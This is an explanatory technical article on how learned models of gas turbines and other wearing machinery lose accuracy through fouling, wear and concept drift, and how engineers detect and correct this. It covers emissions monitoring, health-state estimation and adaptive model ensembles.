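# Learned models of turbines and other plant that wears: how they lose accuracy and how this is caught

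## What these models do and how the machines they describe wear

A learned surrogate model is a mathematical model fitted to a machine's past operating records and used in place of a measurement or a slower physical calculation. Power stations, pipeline companies and factories use such models to estimate how much power a machine should produce, how efficiently it is running, or how much pollution its stack emits. The estimates hold only while the machine remains similar to how it was when the records were made. Machines get dirty, their parts wear, and repair crews clean them or fit new parts, so the estimates can go wrong even if the model hasn't changed. Gas turbines are the best-documented case, partly because regulators in several countries accept calculated emissions in place of measured ones and want proof that the calculation still works.

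### Air, fuel and sensors

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and uses the hot gas to turn a shaft. Outside air first enters the compressor, where rows of rotating blades raise its pressure and temperature. The air then flows into the combustor, where fuel burns at nearly constant pressure. The hot gas expands through the turbine section and turns its blades. *GE Gas Turbine Performance Characteristics* (Brooks, 2000) states that more than half of the work the turbine section does is used to drive the compressor. The rest, typically 30 to 40 percent of the energy in the fuel, is available for a generator or a pump.

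The machine is therefore sensitive to small losses. If the compressor takes 55 of every 100 units of work that the turbine section produces, 45 are left as useful output. A compressor that needs 2 percent more work takes another 1.1 units, which reduces the useful output by about 2.4 percent.

Engineers describe the cycle mainly by its pressure ratio and firing temperature. The pressure ratio is the pressure leaving the compressor divided by the pressure entering it, and the firing temperature is roughly the temperature of the gas as it starts to do work in the turbine section. One large GE model has a pressure ratio of 15.7 and a firing temperature of 1,316 °C. Control systems commonly estimate the firing temperature from the temperature at a cooler point downstream, and wear can make that estimate less accurate. Every industrial gas turbine produces more power on a cold day because cold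 air is denser.

The usual sensors sit along the same path. *Reliable Emission monitoring with WS.PEMS* (Rosbo and Jul-Rasmussen, 2026) lists fourteen measurements for an industrial turbine of about 25 megawatts (MW). They cover the temperature, pressure and humidity of the outside air, conditions at the compressor inlet and outlet, temperature and pressure between the two turbine sections, exhaust temperature, fuel flow and shaft speeds. At steady load, the air left the compressor at about 20.5 bar and 467 °C, the gas between the turbine sections was at about 825 °C, and the exhaust was at about 540 °C. The readings had a standard deviation of nearly 2 percent for compressor discharge pressure and nearly 3 percent for fuel flow. This scatter is as large as the effect of many months of wear.

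None of these sensors measures the physical condition of the blades, seals or fuel nozzles. Engineers have to infer this condition, called the machine's health state, from the sensor readings.

### Three uses

The oldest use is tracking performance. In *Enhancing Turbine Performance Degradation Prediction with Atmospheric Factors*, Jiang, Lin and Mendoza (2016), all at GE, correct a turbine's measured output to standard weather and compare it with the output when the machine was new. A turbine that started at 250 MW and now gives a corrected 240 MW has lost 4 percent. They use a physical calculation for this step, then fit a neural network to predict the loss from 15 operating and atmospheric factors, including dust and sulphur dioxide in the local air. A fitted model can also supply the "as new" output. *Gas Turbine Degradation* (Kurz, Meher-Homji and Brun, 2014) allows for either a manufacturer's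 model or one built from data.

A second group of models calculates emissions, mainly of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and acid rain. Conventionally, a continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) measures the flue gas directly with a set of analysers. A predictive emissions monitoring system (PEMS) instead calculates the emissions from the process sensors. *Model-based emission monitoring* (Bonavita and Callero, 2011) describes an installation at a very large gas-processing plant in the Gulf region. Engineers put a temporary analyser on each turbine stack for about six weeks, paired its readings with the plant's own data, and fitted neural networks to the pairs. The networks replaced the analysers after an official comparison with stack measurements. Other plants keep the analyser and use the model as a backup when the analyser is being repaired or calibrated.

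The attraction of a predictive emissions monitoring system (PEMS) over a continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) is its lower cost. *Development of Predictive Emissions Monitoring System Using Open Source Machine Learning Library* (Si, Tarnoczi and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that a PEMS costs half as much as a CEMS to install and 10 to 20 percent as much to run. The saving on installation is doubtful. *Development of a predictive emissions model using a gradient boosting machine learning method* (Si and Du, 2020) reports that an Arkansas electricity cooperative bought seven commercial PEMS and put their initial cost at about that of analysers, because of software licences and consultants' fees.

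The third use is control. An operator can test settings on the model before trying them on the plant, or the plant's control system can use the model's output as an input. *Virtual continuous emission monitoring system with sensor validation*, a patent from the early 1990s, covers both. Si and colleagues also mention a 2016 model of a Chinese coal-fired boiler, which its developers fitted to ten days of records and then used to find settings that produce less NOx.

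The effect of wear depends on how the model is used. Someone tracking performance wants the model to keep describing the clean machine, because they are looking for a growing gap between the model and the measurements. In an emissions report the same gap is an error, and in a control system it can lead to bad settings.

### Fitting a model and measuring its error

To fit a model, an engineer assembles records that contain both the inputs and the quantity of interest, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output is close to the measured values. The records the algorithm uses for this are the training data. A second set, the validation data, helps the engineer choose between versions of the model or decide when to stop training. The engineer sets the test data aside until the end, then uses them to check how the finished model performs on new records. Engineers use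 these terms loosely, and many call the final set "validation". Bonavita and Callero, for instance, divided about 1,700 hourly records into 50 percent for training, 25 percent for testing and 25 percent for validation.

A residual is the measured value minus the predicted one. If an analyser measures NOx of 20, 25, 30 and 25 parts per million (ppm) in four successive hours, and a model predicts 21, 25, 28 and 26, the residuals are −1, 0, 2 and −1. Four common scores each condense many residuals into one number.

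| Measure | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Average size of the residuals, ignoring their sign | (1 + 0 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 1.0 ppm |
| Root mean square error (RMSE) | Square root of the average squared residual | √((1 + 0 + 4 + 1) / 4) = 1.22 ppm |
| Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) | Average size of the residuals, each as a percentage of its measured value | (5 + 0 + 6.7 + 4) / 4 = 3.9% |
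| R-squared | 1 minus the sum of squared residuals divided by the sum of squared distances of the measurements from their own mean | 1 − 6 / 50 = 0.88 |

RMSE gives more weight to a few large errors than MAE does. MAPE becomes erratic when the measured value is near zero. R-squared is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the mean. It also depends on how much the measurements vary, so the same residuals give a lower R-squared on a machine that runs steadily.

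Some papers instead report the correlation between predicted and measured values, which can hide the kind of error that wear produces. A model whose predictions are 5 ppm too low in each of the four hours has a correlation of 1 with the measurements but an R-squared of −1.

The size of the held-back set matters as well. Jiang and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.905 on the 114 records they trained on and 0.977 on the 12 they held back. A model rarely does better on new records than on its training data, and with only 12 records, chance could explain the higher score.

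### Emissions models since 1973

According to Si and colleagues, the first PEMS dates from 1973 and was a polynomial, based on thermodynamics, that calculated NOx for three gas turbines from their operating readings. Engineers turned it into a computer program in the early 1980s and ran it beside a certified analyser for more than ten years. The first installation in the United States was in 1990, on a turbine at a gas pipeline station in Washington State. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved its first PEMS in June 1993. That system used 22 process readings from a gas-fired boiler in Arkansas.

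Neural networks came into use at about the same time. The virtual-sensor patent describes the procedure most later systems follow: connect an analyser, train a network on its readings, remove the analyser, and occasionally bring one back to check the network. The patent already provides for retraining the network if the plant has changed through "capital improvements, age, etc."

Si and Du sort the field into three generations: physical formulas, then statistical models, then neural networks. These generations overlap, since several of the physical models they cite are newer than the patent. But models did become easier to build. In their 2019 study, Si and colleagues used free software to fit networks with eight inputs to 12,086 hourly records from a Canadian cogeneration unit (a plant that makes both electricity and steam). The best network had a mean absolute error of 0.60 kilograms of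 NOx per hour on 3,020 test records. A year later, Si and Du used gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. Their boiler model reached a correlation of 0.98 on about 50,000 test samples.

*Tabular Machine Learning Methods for Predicting Gas Turbine Emissions* (Potts, Hackney and Leontidis, 2023) compares gradient boosting with a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) and with a physical model that Siemens Energy uses. Gradient boosting had the lowest mean absolute error on average, but the transformer had a lower root mean square error, so it presumably made fewer large errors. The data came from a test bed, so we can learn little from them about a machine after years in service. Physical models are also still in use. Rosbo and Jul-Rasmussen's current system is based on mass and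 energy balances, and uses the overlap between sensors to find faulty ones.

Si and colleagues counted 26 US generating units that received approval for a predictive emissions monitoring system (PEMS) between 2001 and 2018, 22 of them gas turbines. A vendor told them there were more than 300 other systems in the country under different rules, some of them only backups. They also describe a team in Taiwan that had a statistical model that worked at one power station and tried it in 2010 on a unit of the same size and type at another. The model did not work there, and the team blamed differences in the condition, operation and maintenance of the equipment.

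### How gas turbines wear

Engineers classify wear by what it takes to undo it. Kurz and colleagues distinguish losses that operators can recover by washing, losses that need an overhaul with new parts, and losses that remain even after an overhaul. They describe one engine that went back to the factory after several thousand hours. Washing it and readjusting its guide vanes, which steer air into the compressor, recovered much of the apparent loss, but the engine still produced 2.5 percent less power than when new.

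Fouling, the build-up of dirt on the compressor blades, is the most important form of wear. Meher-Homji and Bromley, in *Gas Turbine Axial Compressor Fouling and Washing*, cite estimates that it accounts for 70 to 85 percent of the performance turbines lose in operation. Smoke, oil mist, salt and fine dust, mostly in particles smaller than 10 micrometres, stick to the blades and roughen them. Less air then passes through the compressor, and compressing it takes more work. Filters help, but a turbine takes in so much air that one part per million of dirt adds up to several tonnes a year.

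A single water wash reverses much of this. To wash the compressor thoroughly, the crew shuts the machine down, lets it cool (eight to ten hours for a large one), then soaks and rinses the compressor while it turns slowly. Crews can also spray the compressor while it runs, which slows the build-up but carries some dirt to the rear blades. Kurz and colleagues describe an engine that ran for 3,500 hours, about five months, in salty air containing jet exhaust, without a detergent wash. Washing it raised its power by 9.7 percent, back to about what it had produced when new. Only part of this gain came from cleaner blades. The dirt had also disturbed the relation between the firing temperature and the downstream temperature that the controller relied on, so the engine had been running cooler than its designers intended.

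Washing does not always achieve so much. *Comparison of Gas Turbine Degradations Employed at Five Natural Gas Compressor Station Sites* (Botros, Hartloper and colleagues, 2015) followed five Canadian pipeline turbines for years. At a station in a forest, compressor efficiency fell by 2.5 percentage points over 12,145 hours, and a wash during that time regained only 0.3 points. Excerpts from the work in Turbomachinery Magazine's *Gas turbine losses* (2015) suggest why. Engines in clean forest air had little dirt to wash off, while permanent loss was greater in engines that worked harder, and this one ran close to full load. The explanation is plausible, but five engines of three types are a weak basis for a general rule.

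Larger particles erode the blades, chipping and reshaping them. On land, good filters stop most of these particles, but water droplets from inlet cooling can do the same damage. Clearances, the gaps between blade tips and casing, widen as parts rub and bearings loosen, and more air leaks back through them. If the gap grows from 1 to 3.5 percent of the blade's width, that row of blades can lose up to 15 percent of its pressure ratio. Repairing erosion or widened clearances requires new or refurbished parts, as does repairing most damage in the hot section, where wear depends heavily on the fuel. Kurz and colleagues cite an offshore turbine whose high-pressure turbine section lost over 2.5 percent of its efficiency in 3,300 hours on diesel, then wore much more slowly on natural gas. The whole engine had lost 2.5 percent after 22,000 hours.

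Combustor ageing probably affects emissions more than power. Low-NOx combustors mix the fuel thoroughly with surplus air to keep the flame cool. Carbon deposits or erosion in the fuel nozzles make the fuel distribution uneven, and pockets with too much fuel burn hotter and form more NOx. The remedy is to clean or replace the nozzles; washing the compressor does not help.

Brooks gives a typical total loss of 2 to 6 percent over the first 24,000 hours (nearly three years of continuous running), or 1 to 1.5 percent if the owner replaces worn parts. Individual machines vary so much with air, fuel and load that Kurz and colleagues call the rate "impossible to predict with reasonable accuracy". Steam turbines similarly lose efficiency as their seals wear, and condensers as slime coats their tubes.

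A calculation by Kurz and colleagues shows how wear appears in the sensor readings. They took a GE turbine at full load on a 20 °C day and imposed fouling that cut its airflow by 7 percent and its compressor efficiency by 3.5 percent. Power fell from 81.7 to 73.1 MW, the pressure ratio fell from 12.4 to 11.5, and the exhaust became 11 °C hotter. The temperature of the air leaving the compressor hardly moved, from 369.5 to 367.9 °C. The loss of compressor efficiency shows up only when an engineer combines readings, with the formula that Botros and colleagues use:

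efficiency = T₁ × [r^((k − 1)/k) − 1] / (T₂ − T₁)

Here T₁ and T₂ are the absolute temperatures of the air entering and leaving the compressor, r is the pressure ratio, and k is a property of air, about 1.4. The formula gives roughly 88 percent for the clean machine and 85 percent for the fouled one.

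## Why wear makes an accurate model wrong

The output of a machine depends on the inputs that the plant measures, such as air temperature and fuel flow, and on the health state, which it does not measure. If x stands for the inputs and h for the health state, the true output is

y = f(x, h)

plus some measurement noise. The training records contain x and y but not h. An algorithm that minimises the squared error on those records therefore approaches an average:

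model(x) = average of f(x, h) over the values of h that occurred with x in the training records

If the records come from the weeks after an overhaul, h hardly varies and the model describes a clean machine. If they cover a whole year, the model describes a machine in average condition, and the effect of wear looks like noise. In both cases the error grows as h moves away from its training average, however good the original fit was.

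### A worked example

Take an imaginary turbine whose full-load power depends only on the air temperature T and a single health number h:

P = h × (100 − 0.6 × (T − 15)) MW

The engineers fit their model while h is 1.00, so it reproduces the expression in brackets exactly. Dirt then lowers h to 0.96. At 15 °C the model predicts 100 MW and the machine produces 96 MW, a residual of −4 MW, or 4.2 percent of the measured power. At 30 °C the model predicts 91 MW and the machine produces 87.4 MW, so the residual shrinks to −3.6 MW but is still 4.2 percent of the measured power. Multiplying every prediction by 0.96 would therefore correct the model at all temperatures, while subtracting 4 MW would make the prediction 0.4 MW too low at 30 °C.

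Only the combination of 96 MW and 15 °C is new. The temperature record looks normal throughout because the weather hasn't changed, and the clean machine also produces 96 MW whenever the air is at 21.7 °C. Nobody can see the new combination without measuring the power.

Wear that follows the seasons causes a subtler error. *A Forward Model for Route- and Season-Dependent High-Pressure Compressor Efficiency Deterioration* (2026) calculates the fouling of aircraft engines from the particles they take in, and the result depends on the route and the time of year. Suppose the imaginary turbine has an h of 1.00 on winter days at 5 °C and 0.97 on summer days at 30 °C, so that it produces 106 and 88.3 MW. A straight line through these two points falls by 0.71 MW per degree instead of the true 0.6, because it includes the loss from dirt as well as the loss from heat. The model works well as long as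 each year resembles the last. But if the crew washes the compressor in June, the clean machine produces 91 MW at 30 °C, while the model still predicts 88.3.

### Concept drift and input shift

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, describe such changes with probabilities. The probability of seeing a given input together with a given output has two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

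P(x) describes how often each input value occurs, and P(y | x) describes how likely each output is for a given input. Wear changes P(y | x), which is concept drift in the narrow sense. An input shift changes P(x) but not P(y | x), as when a hot summer brings more days at 30 °C. Lu and colleagues use "concept drift" for both changes, while other writers call them real and virtual drift.

Hotvedt, Grimstad and Imsland (2022) give a small example in *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications*. Let y = ax + b, with a equal to 1. The average output rises by 3 if the average input rises from 0 to 3, but also if the inputs stay the same and b rises from 0 to 3. The output alone doesn't show which has happened. The same problem arises in the oil wells they study, where models estimate the flow from pressures and valve positions. As the reservoir empties, the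 pressures fall, which is an input shift. Sand also wears the equipment, which changes the flow at the same pressures. Hotvedt and colleagues believe that the input shift matters more, but they admit that the two are hard to separate.

Errors caused by wear need a different remedy from errors caused by using a model outside its operating envelope, the range of inputs over which it has been shown to work. A model fitted to days between 5 and 25 °C may fail at 35 °C even on a clean machine, because 35 °C is outside that range. Records from other hot days would help, even old ones. After wear, however, old records contribute to the error because they describe how the machine behaved before it wore.

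Whether a change is concept drift or an input shift also depends on what the plant's sensors measure. Xu, Xu and Yan (2017), in *Power Plant Performance Modeling with Concept Drift*, give the example of a duct burner, which burns extra fuel in a turbine's exhaust to make more steam. They count switching it on as concept drift because it changes the relation between the plant's power and its other readings. If the model took the switch position as an input, the same event would be an input shift. Wear would also be an input shift if sensors could measure h directly.

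Concept drift doesn't always make predictions worse. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls the connection between drift and worse predictions "rather vague", since it depends on the model and the circumstances. For example, a loss of full-load power doesn't affect a power model's score while the machine runs at half load.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Wear produces all the usual patterns of drift. Xu and colleagues use a water wash as their example of sudden drift, because it raises the compressor's efficiency at once. Their example of gradual drift is the wearing of parts. Lu and colleagues would call steady wear incremental drift. They use "gradual" for a period when the old and new relations alternate, as might happen at a plant that switches to a new fuel more and more often.

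Drift is recurring when an earlier relation comes back. Fouling and washing cause this kind of drift, though the earlier relation doesn't return perfectly. Hepperle, Therkorn and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment of Gas Turbine and Combined Cycle Power Plant Performance Degradation*, examined large Alstom turbines. They found that compressor efficiency measured just after each thorough wash fell roughly along a straight line over time, with a slope that differed between plants. Between washes, efficiency dropped below this line. A model of the clean machine should therefore be nearly right again after each wash, but a little less so every year. Just after a wash, it may still be more accurate than a model fitted to the previous month, when the compressor was at its dirtiest.

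### Adding a sensor that responds to wear

The obvious remedy is to give the model an input that changes with h, such as the pressure at the compressor outlet, which fouling lowers. Suppose that in the imaginary turbine this pressure is p = h × (15 − 0.09 × (T − 15)) bar. At 15 °C, it falls from 15.0 to 14.4 bar as h falls from 1 to 0.96. Together, T and p seem to provide enough information for the model to account for changes in h.

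But if all the model's training records come from the clean machine, p adds no information to T. Many formulas then fit the records equally well but give different predictions once the machine wears.

| Formula | Clean machine at 15 °C | Worn machine at 15 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 − 0.6 × (T − 15) | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 6.67 × p | 100 MW | 96 MW |
| 200 − 1.2 × (T − 15) − 6.67 × p | 100 MW | 104 MW |
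| Actual power | 100 MW | 96 MW |

The last of these formulas does worse than a model that leaves out the pressure. The clean records don't rule it out, so noise and the algorithm's settings determine which formula the engineer gets. A few weeks of records from the worn machine would be enough to choose between them.

In real engines, sensor readings rarely track power this closely. Kurz and colleagues explain that wear in one component also leaves it poorly matched to the others, which adds to the engine's loss. Pressure and power therefore needn't fall in the same proportion, so a formula based on pressure alone may remove only part of the error.

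*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) gives general conditions under which such an indirect sign of a hidden variable, or proxy, is enough. It assumes that only the distribution of the hidden variable changes, while its effects on everything else stay the same. Every hidden state the model will meet must also have some chance of occurring in the training data. If the hidden variable has a fixed number of states, the proxy needs at least that many distinguishable values, and the data must come from at least that many settings with sufficiently different mixtures of the states. For a turbine that can be clean, fouled, or both fouled and eroded, this means three or more training periods in which these conditions occur in different proportions.

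Wear is continuous, though, and Tsai and colleagues show that no finite number of settings guarantees the right answer for a continuous hidden variable. They expect the error to shrink as settings are added, and in their experiments two were enough for useful predictions. For machinery, the assumption about constant effects may be the bigger weakness, because fitting a redesigned part or recalibrating a pressure sensor changes the proxy's value at a given state of health.

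*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the proxy distinguish every hidden state. In its example, an inspector judges the build quality of drones from several manufacturers but gives the same mark to some that differ in quality. The paper groups hidden states that the proxy can't separate, and proves that the right predictor is still recoverable if the training settings mix these groups in sufficiently different ways. States in the same group must also affect the output in the same way. If two states produce the same discharge pressure but different emissions, you can't tell from the pressure which emissions to expect.

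In *New Alstom Monitoring Tools Leveraging Artificial Neural Network Technologies*, Palmé, Breuhaus and colleagues advise that when a model of the healthy machine is used to track wear, a drop in compressor efficiency should ideally not affect any of its inputs. Otherwise the prediction falls as the machine wears, which shrinks the gap between prediction and measurement that should reveal the wear. They mainly used weather readings and the angles of the compressor's inlet guide vanes as inputs. At one plant, the power predictions were within about 0.2 percent on later records, but the team tested within three months of training to limit the effect of wear. At another plant, a network trained on one turbine gave unreliable power predictions for its neighbour of the same type. Differences in the turbines' health or sensors may have contributed.

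### How the controller moves the symptom

In the example, wear lowers the power because the turbine is at full load. Most of the time a controller holds some quantity constant, and wear then changes other quantities instead.

Suppose the grid operator asks the imaginary turbine for 80 MW at 15 °C. This takes 80 percent of the clean machine's capacity and 83 percent of the worn machine's. The controller adds fuel until the generator produces 80 MW, so the power output looks normal, but fuel flow and firing temperature are higher than before. A model that predicts fuel use from power and weather will now give values that are too low. A model that predicts nitrogen oxides from the same inputs may also be wrong, because the combustor is running under different conditions.

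At full load the controller instead limits the firing temperature, and the power falls. Kurz and colleagues add that engines with two separate shafts show wear differently depending on whether shaft speed or firing temperature reaches its limit first. The place where the controller measures temperature also matters. According to Palmé and colleagues, even a change in the weather affects a turbine that holds its exhaust temperature constant differently from one that holds its inlet temperature constant. The same wear can therefore appear in different variables in records from different control modes.

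Control also makes concept drift harder to distinguish from input shift. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) describes how a controller can compensate for a disturbance and settle the process in a new steady condition that the modelling data don't contain. This happens when a controller holds a worn turbine at 80 MW. The fuel flow moves to a new value, and the relation between fuel flow and power also changes. An alarm on the inputs may go off, but it can't show how much of the change is due to wear.

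### Other causes of the same residual

A residual of −4 MW at 15 °C can have several causes other than a dirty compressor.

| Cause | How power appears 4 MW too low | Evidence that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Fouling | Dirt reduces airflow and efficiency | Most of the residual disappears after a wash |
| Lasting wear | Eroded blades or wide clearances waste energy | The residual remains after a wash and a sensor calibration |
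| Power meter reads low | The machine still produces 100 MW | A second meter; unchanged fuel flow and temperatures |
| Air thermometer reads 6.7 °C low | The air is really at 21.7 °C | A second thermometer or a nearby weather station |
| Control thermometer reads high | The controller cuts the fuel, so power really falls | Calibration of the thermometer |
| New fuel | Its composition changes the hot gas | Fuel analysis and delivery dates |
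| Retuning | New settings lower the firing temperature | A log of control settings |
| Overhaul | New parts or clearances differ from those in the training records | Maintenance records and a performance test |

A faulty control thermometer is hard to distinguish from wear because it causes a real loss of power. Hepperle and colleagues list degraded thermocouples and water in the pipes leading to pressure sensors among the causes of apparent deterioration, partly because the control system responds to the false readings. Recalibration restores the power without any work on the turbine.

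The shape of the residual over time helps narrow down the cause. A retuning should produce a step on a known date, while fouling should produce a slope that ends at the next wash. But a sensor can drift as slowly as a compressor fouls, so timing alone won't always tell them apart.

To separate fouling from lasting wear, Hepperle and colleagues took readings from the most stable full-load period of each day. They corrected these for weather, fuel type, guide-vane angle and other conditions, and for known sensor faults and leaks. A thorough wash with the turbine shut down then removed the fouling, and they attributed the remaining loss to lasting wear. They checked this with performance tests using special instruments on a freshly washed machine, which some service contracts require about every 8,000 operating hours. Even then, poor washing leaves dirt that looks like lasting wear, and a machine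 that hasn't fully warmed up has different clearances.

Their results also show why a single health number is not enough. Washing raised power by more than the gain in compressor efficiency could explain, and they attributed the rest to recovered airflow. For each 1 percent gain in efficiency, airflow rose by 1 to 2.5 percent, depending on the site. The ratio was higher at dirty sites near the sea, probably because more of the dirt there settles on the front blades.

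Repairs can cause the same confusion in other machines. Tveten and Stakkeland (2025), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, studied 45 electric motors on fifteen ships, using a model that predicts winding temperature. On several ships the temperatures shifted abruptly. In one motor the residual moved from about 0 to about −7 and stayed there. The motor was healthy, but a maintenance job had changed how it was cooled.

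A model that ignores such a change can hide a real fault. If better cooling has lowered the residual by 7, overheating has to raise it by 7 just to bring it back to zero. Worse cooling raises the residual and causes false alarms. Tveten and Stakkeland added 1,000 simulated faults to the ships' records. Without correction, the detector raised 13 false alarms when they removed the temperature shifts from the data, and 189 when they reversed the shifts so that the motors ran hotter. Their faults developed within hours, and they counted a change as drift only if it lasted more than a day, so they could tell the two apart by duration. Duration wouldn't separate fouling from a slowly drifting sensor, since both take months.

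### Estimating the health state

Another approach is to put health numbers such as h into the model and keep estimating them from the plant's records. A physical formula supplies the known relations, such as the balance of mass and energy. In the imaginary turbine, a reading of 96 MW at 15 °C gives h = 96/100 = 0.96, which an engineer can use to predict the power at other temperatures.

A single noisy reading would give a poor estimate of h, so engineers often use a Kalman filter, which predicts the next sensor readings from the current estimate, compares them with the actual readings, and corrects the estimate by part of the difference. If h has just fallen to 0.96 and each correction covers a tenth of the gap, the estimate goes from 1.000 to 0.996, then to 0.992, and reaches 0.974 after ten readings. Larger corrections would make the estimate respond faster to changes such as a wash, but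 they would also average out less of the noise.

Hybrid models combine physical calculation with learned parts. In *A Thermodynamic based and Data Driven Hybrid Network for Gas Turbine Modeling*, Ren, Qin and Xu (2021) represent each component of an aircraft engine with its own small neural network and connect the networks in the order air flows through the engine. They train the combined network first on simulated engines and then on flight data, with penalties for violating the balance of mass or power. They used 26,970 flight records for training and testing. The largest error in exhaust temperature was about 7 percent, compared with roughly 12 percent for an adjusted physical model and 15 percent for an ordinary neural network.

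That comparison supports the physical structure, but it doesn't show that the model can track wear. Its inputs are pressures, speeds and flows, with no measure of the engine's health. The component networks learn the engine's condition from their training records and must be retrained when it changes. *Aircraft Fuel Flow Modelling with Ageing Effects* (2025) finds the same gap in hybrid models of aircraft fuel use. Tuning a physical model to each aircraft has cut errors on individual flights from about 3 percent to under 1 percent, but most such models assume that an aircraft's performance stays constant over time.

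### When the sensors cannot identify the health state

Estimating h works only if different values of h produce different readings. Suppose the power depends on the product of a compressor factor and a turbine factor, and this product has fallen to 0.96. The compressor may have lost 4 percent and the turbine nothing, or each may have lost about 2 percent. Power readings alone cannot distinguish these cases, however many there are or however precise they are.

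A second sensor can help distinguish compressor wear from turbine wear if the two affect its reading differently. *Enhancing Fault Detection and Isolation in an All-Electric Auxiliary Power Unit (APU)* (2025) notes that, in the small turbines that supply aircraft with electricity, compressor wear typically lowers both efficiency and flow, while turbine wear lowers efficiency but raises flow. A sensor whose reading depends on flow can therefore tell them apart.

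Large engines usually have more unknowns than sensors. *Optimal Tuner Selection for Kalman Filter-Based Aircraft Engine Performance Estimation* (Simon and Garg, 2010), a NASA paper, shows how to choose a smaller set of tuning values that minimizes the estimation error. *An Integrated Approach for Aircraft Engine Performance Estimation and Fault Diagnostics* (Simon and Armstrong, 2012) extends the work to engines that wear slowly and may also develop a fault. These methods give usable estimates, but they can't supply information that the sensors lack.

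*A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation* (Leyli-Abadi, Thil and colleagues, 2026) simulates an aircraft engine with seven sensors. Ten numbers describe the engine's health, an efficiency and a flow factor for each of five components. Because there are three more health numbers than sensors, for small changes at one operating condition there are at least three independent directions in which the engine's health can change without changing any reading.

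They generated more than 500 engine histories of up to 2,000 time steps. Components wore at varying speeds, and maintenance every 200 to 500 steps recovered 60 to 80 percent of the loss. They added noise of up to 2 percent of each sensor's range, then compared several methods of estimating the ten health numbers from the readings.

| Method | Average percentage error | Average correlation with true health |
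|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, current readings only | 20% | 0.95 |
| Neural network, current readings only | 17% | 0.97 |
| Recurrent neural network, with past readings | 14% | 0.97 |
| Kalman filter | 15% | 0.98 |
| Two networks that learn mainly from unlabelled sensor data | 29% and 30% | 0.88 and 0.91 |

Using past readings helped because health states that look alike at one moment may have different histories. The Kalman filter did about as well as the best network, but its estimates drifted over time and it handled maintenance events poorly.

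The averages cover a wide range of errors across the health numbers. With the recurrent network, the error was 4 percent for the easiest health number, 27 percent for the airflow of the booster (a small compressor behind the fan), and 22 and 28 percent for the two low-pressure turbine numbers. Leyli-Abadi and colleagues explain that the booster's airflow is tied to the fan's, and that the low-pressure turbine sits at the end of the gas path, where everything upstream affects its readings.

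These percentages probably overstate the problem, because the health numbers start at zero in a new engine and percentage errors become large near zero. The typical absolute error of the better methods seems to be about 0.1 percentage points of efficiency or flow. However, the test was easier than real use, because the Kalman filter used the same simulator that had produced the data, and the networks in the first three rows were trained on the true health numbers, which no operator of a real engine has.

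This ambiguity matters less when only the model's output is needed. A power model, for example, doesn't have to distinguish two health states that give the same readings and the same power. Emissions are harder to predict because a worn fuel nozzle can raise nitrogen oxides while hardly affecting the pressures, shaft speeds and power that the model receives. Two machines with identical inputs can then have different emissions, and only a measurement of the flue gas will show the difference.

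## Simulation experiments in which the wear is known

Plant records don't contain a machine's true health state, so researchers can't use them to work out exactly how much of a learned model's error comes from wear. In a simulation, they choose the health state by inventing a wear history. They feed this history into a physical model of the machine, together with weather and operating data, and record the power or temperatures it calculates. They then measure how well the learned model predicts those values without being given the wear history.

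Researchers can also run the same week of weather with a clean compressor and with a dirty one, so that any difference must come from the dirt. They can simulate hundreds of washes, whereas Botros and colleagues recorded fewer than 20 on five pipeline turbines in nearly eight years. A simulated turbine also has a complete history. One of the five real turbines improved between washes for no known reason, and Botros and colleagues suspect that someone replaced a part without logging it properly.

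### An ensemble that keeps learning

GE Global Research, a laboratory of the turbine maker, published two such studies in 2017. In the one that treats a water wash as sudden drift, Xu and colleagues wanted to predict a gas turbine's power and heat rate, the fuel energy it burns per unit of electricity. They took nine inputs from a real plant's records, including the weather, the guide-vane angle, the compressor's airflow and the firing temperature that the controller calculates. They added an invented compressor efficiency and used GE's simulator to calculate the power and heat rate.

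The simulated efficiency was a multiplier that started at 1. In a year-long series, it fell in a straight line to 0.9, jumped to 1.1 at record 40,000 to represent a wash, stayed there for 10,000 records and then fell again. Xu and colleagues also generated 500 shorter series of 2,000 records each. The efficiency jumped in 265 of these and only declined in the other 235.

The basic model is a small neural network called an extreme learning machine. The connections from its inputs to its hidden layer are random and fixed, so training fits only the output weights. This is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve quickly and update one record at a time. The updated weights are the same as if the algorithm had refitted the network to every record so far, so old records count as much as new ones.

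This makes a single updated network slow to respond to a wash. Suppose the imaginary turbine from the previous section produces 96 MW at 15 °C for 1,000 records, and a wash then restores it to 100 MW. A model that weights all records equally predicts 96.4 MW after 100 new records at 15 °C, and reaches 98 MW only after 1,000.

Xu and colleagues therefore used an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions the algorithm combines. They adapted it from an earlier method called DOER. For each new record, the algorithm works as follows:

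1. Every network makes a prediction, and the algorithm takes a weighted average.
2. The measured value arrives. The algorithm updates each network's mean squared error over recent records and sets its weight to exp(−(e − m)/m), where e is the network's own error and m is the median error of the group. A network at the median gets a weight of 1, and one with twice the median error gets 0.37.
3. Every network updates its output weights with the new record.
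4. The short-term memory takes in the new record and drops its oldest one. The long-term memory is the same size but holds a random sample of the whole history. With a size of 1,000, record number 40,000 has a 1 in 40 chance of entering it and displacing another record.
5. If the ensemble's percentage error on the record was above a set threshold, the algorithm trains a new network on similar records from both memories.
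6. If there are now too many networks, the algorithm removes the one with the largest recent error.

After a large change, the error can exceed the threshold several times in a row. The algorithm adds a network each time, so new networks can replace the old ones within a few records. In the year-long series, lower thresholds generally gave lower errors, and a memory of 500 or 1,000 records worked well.

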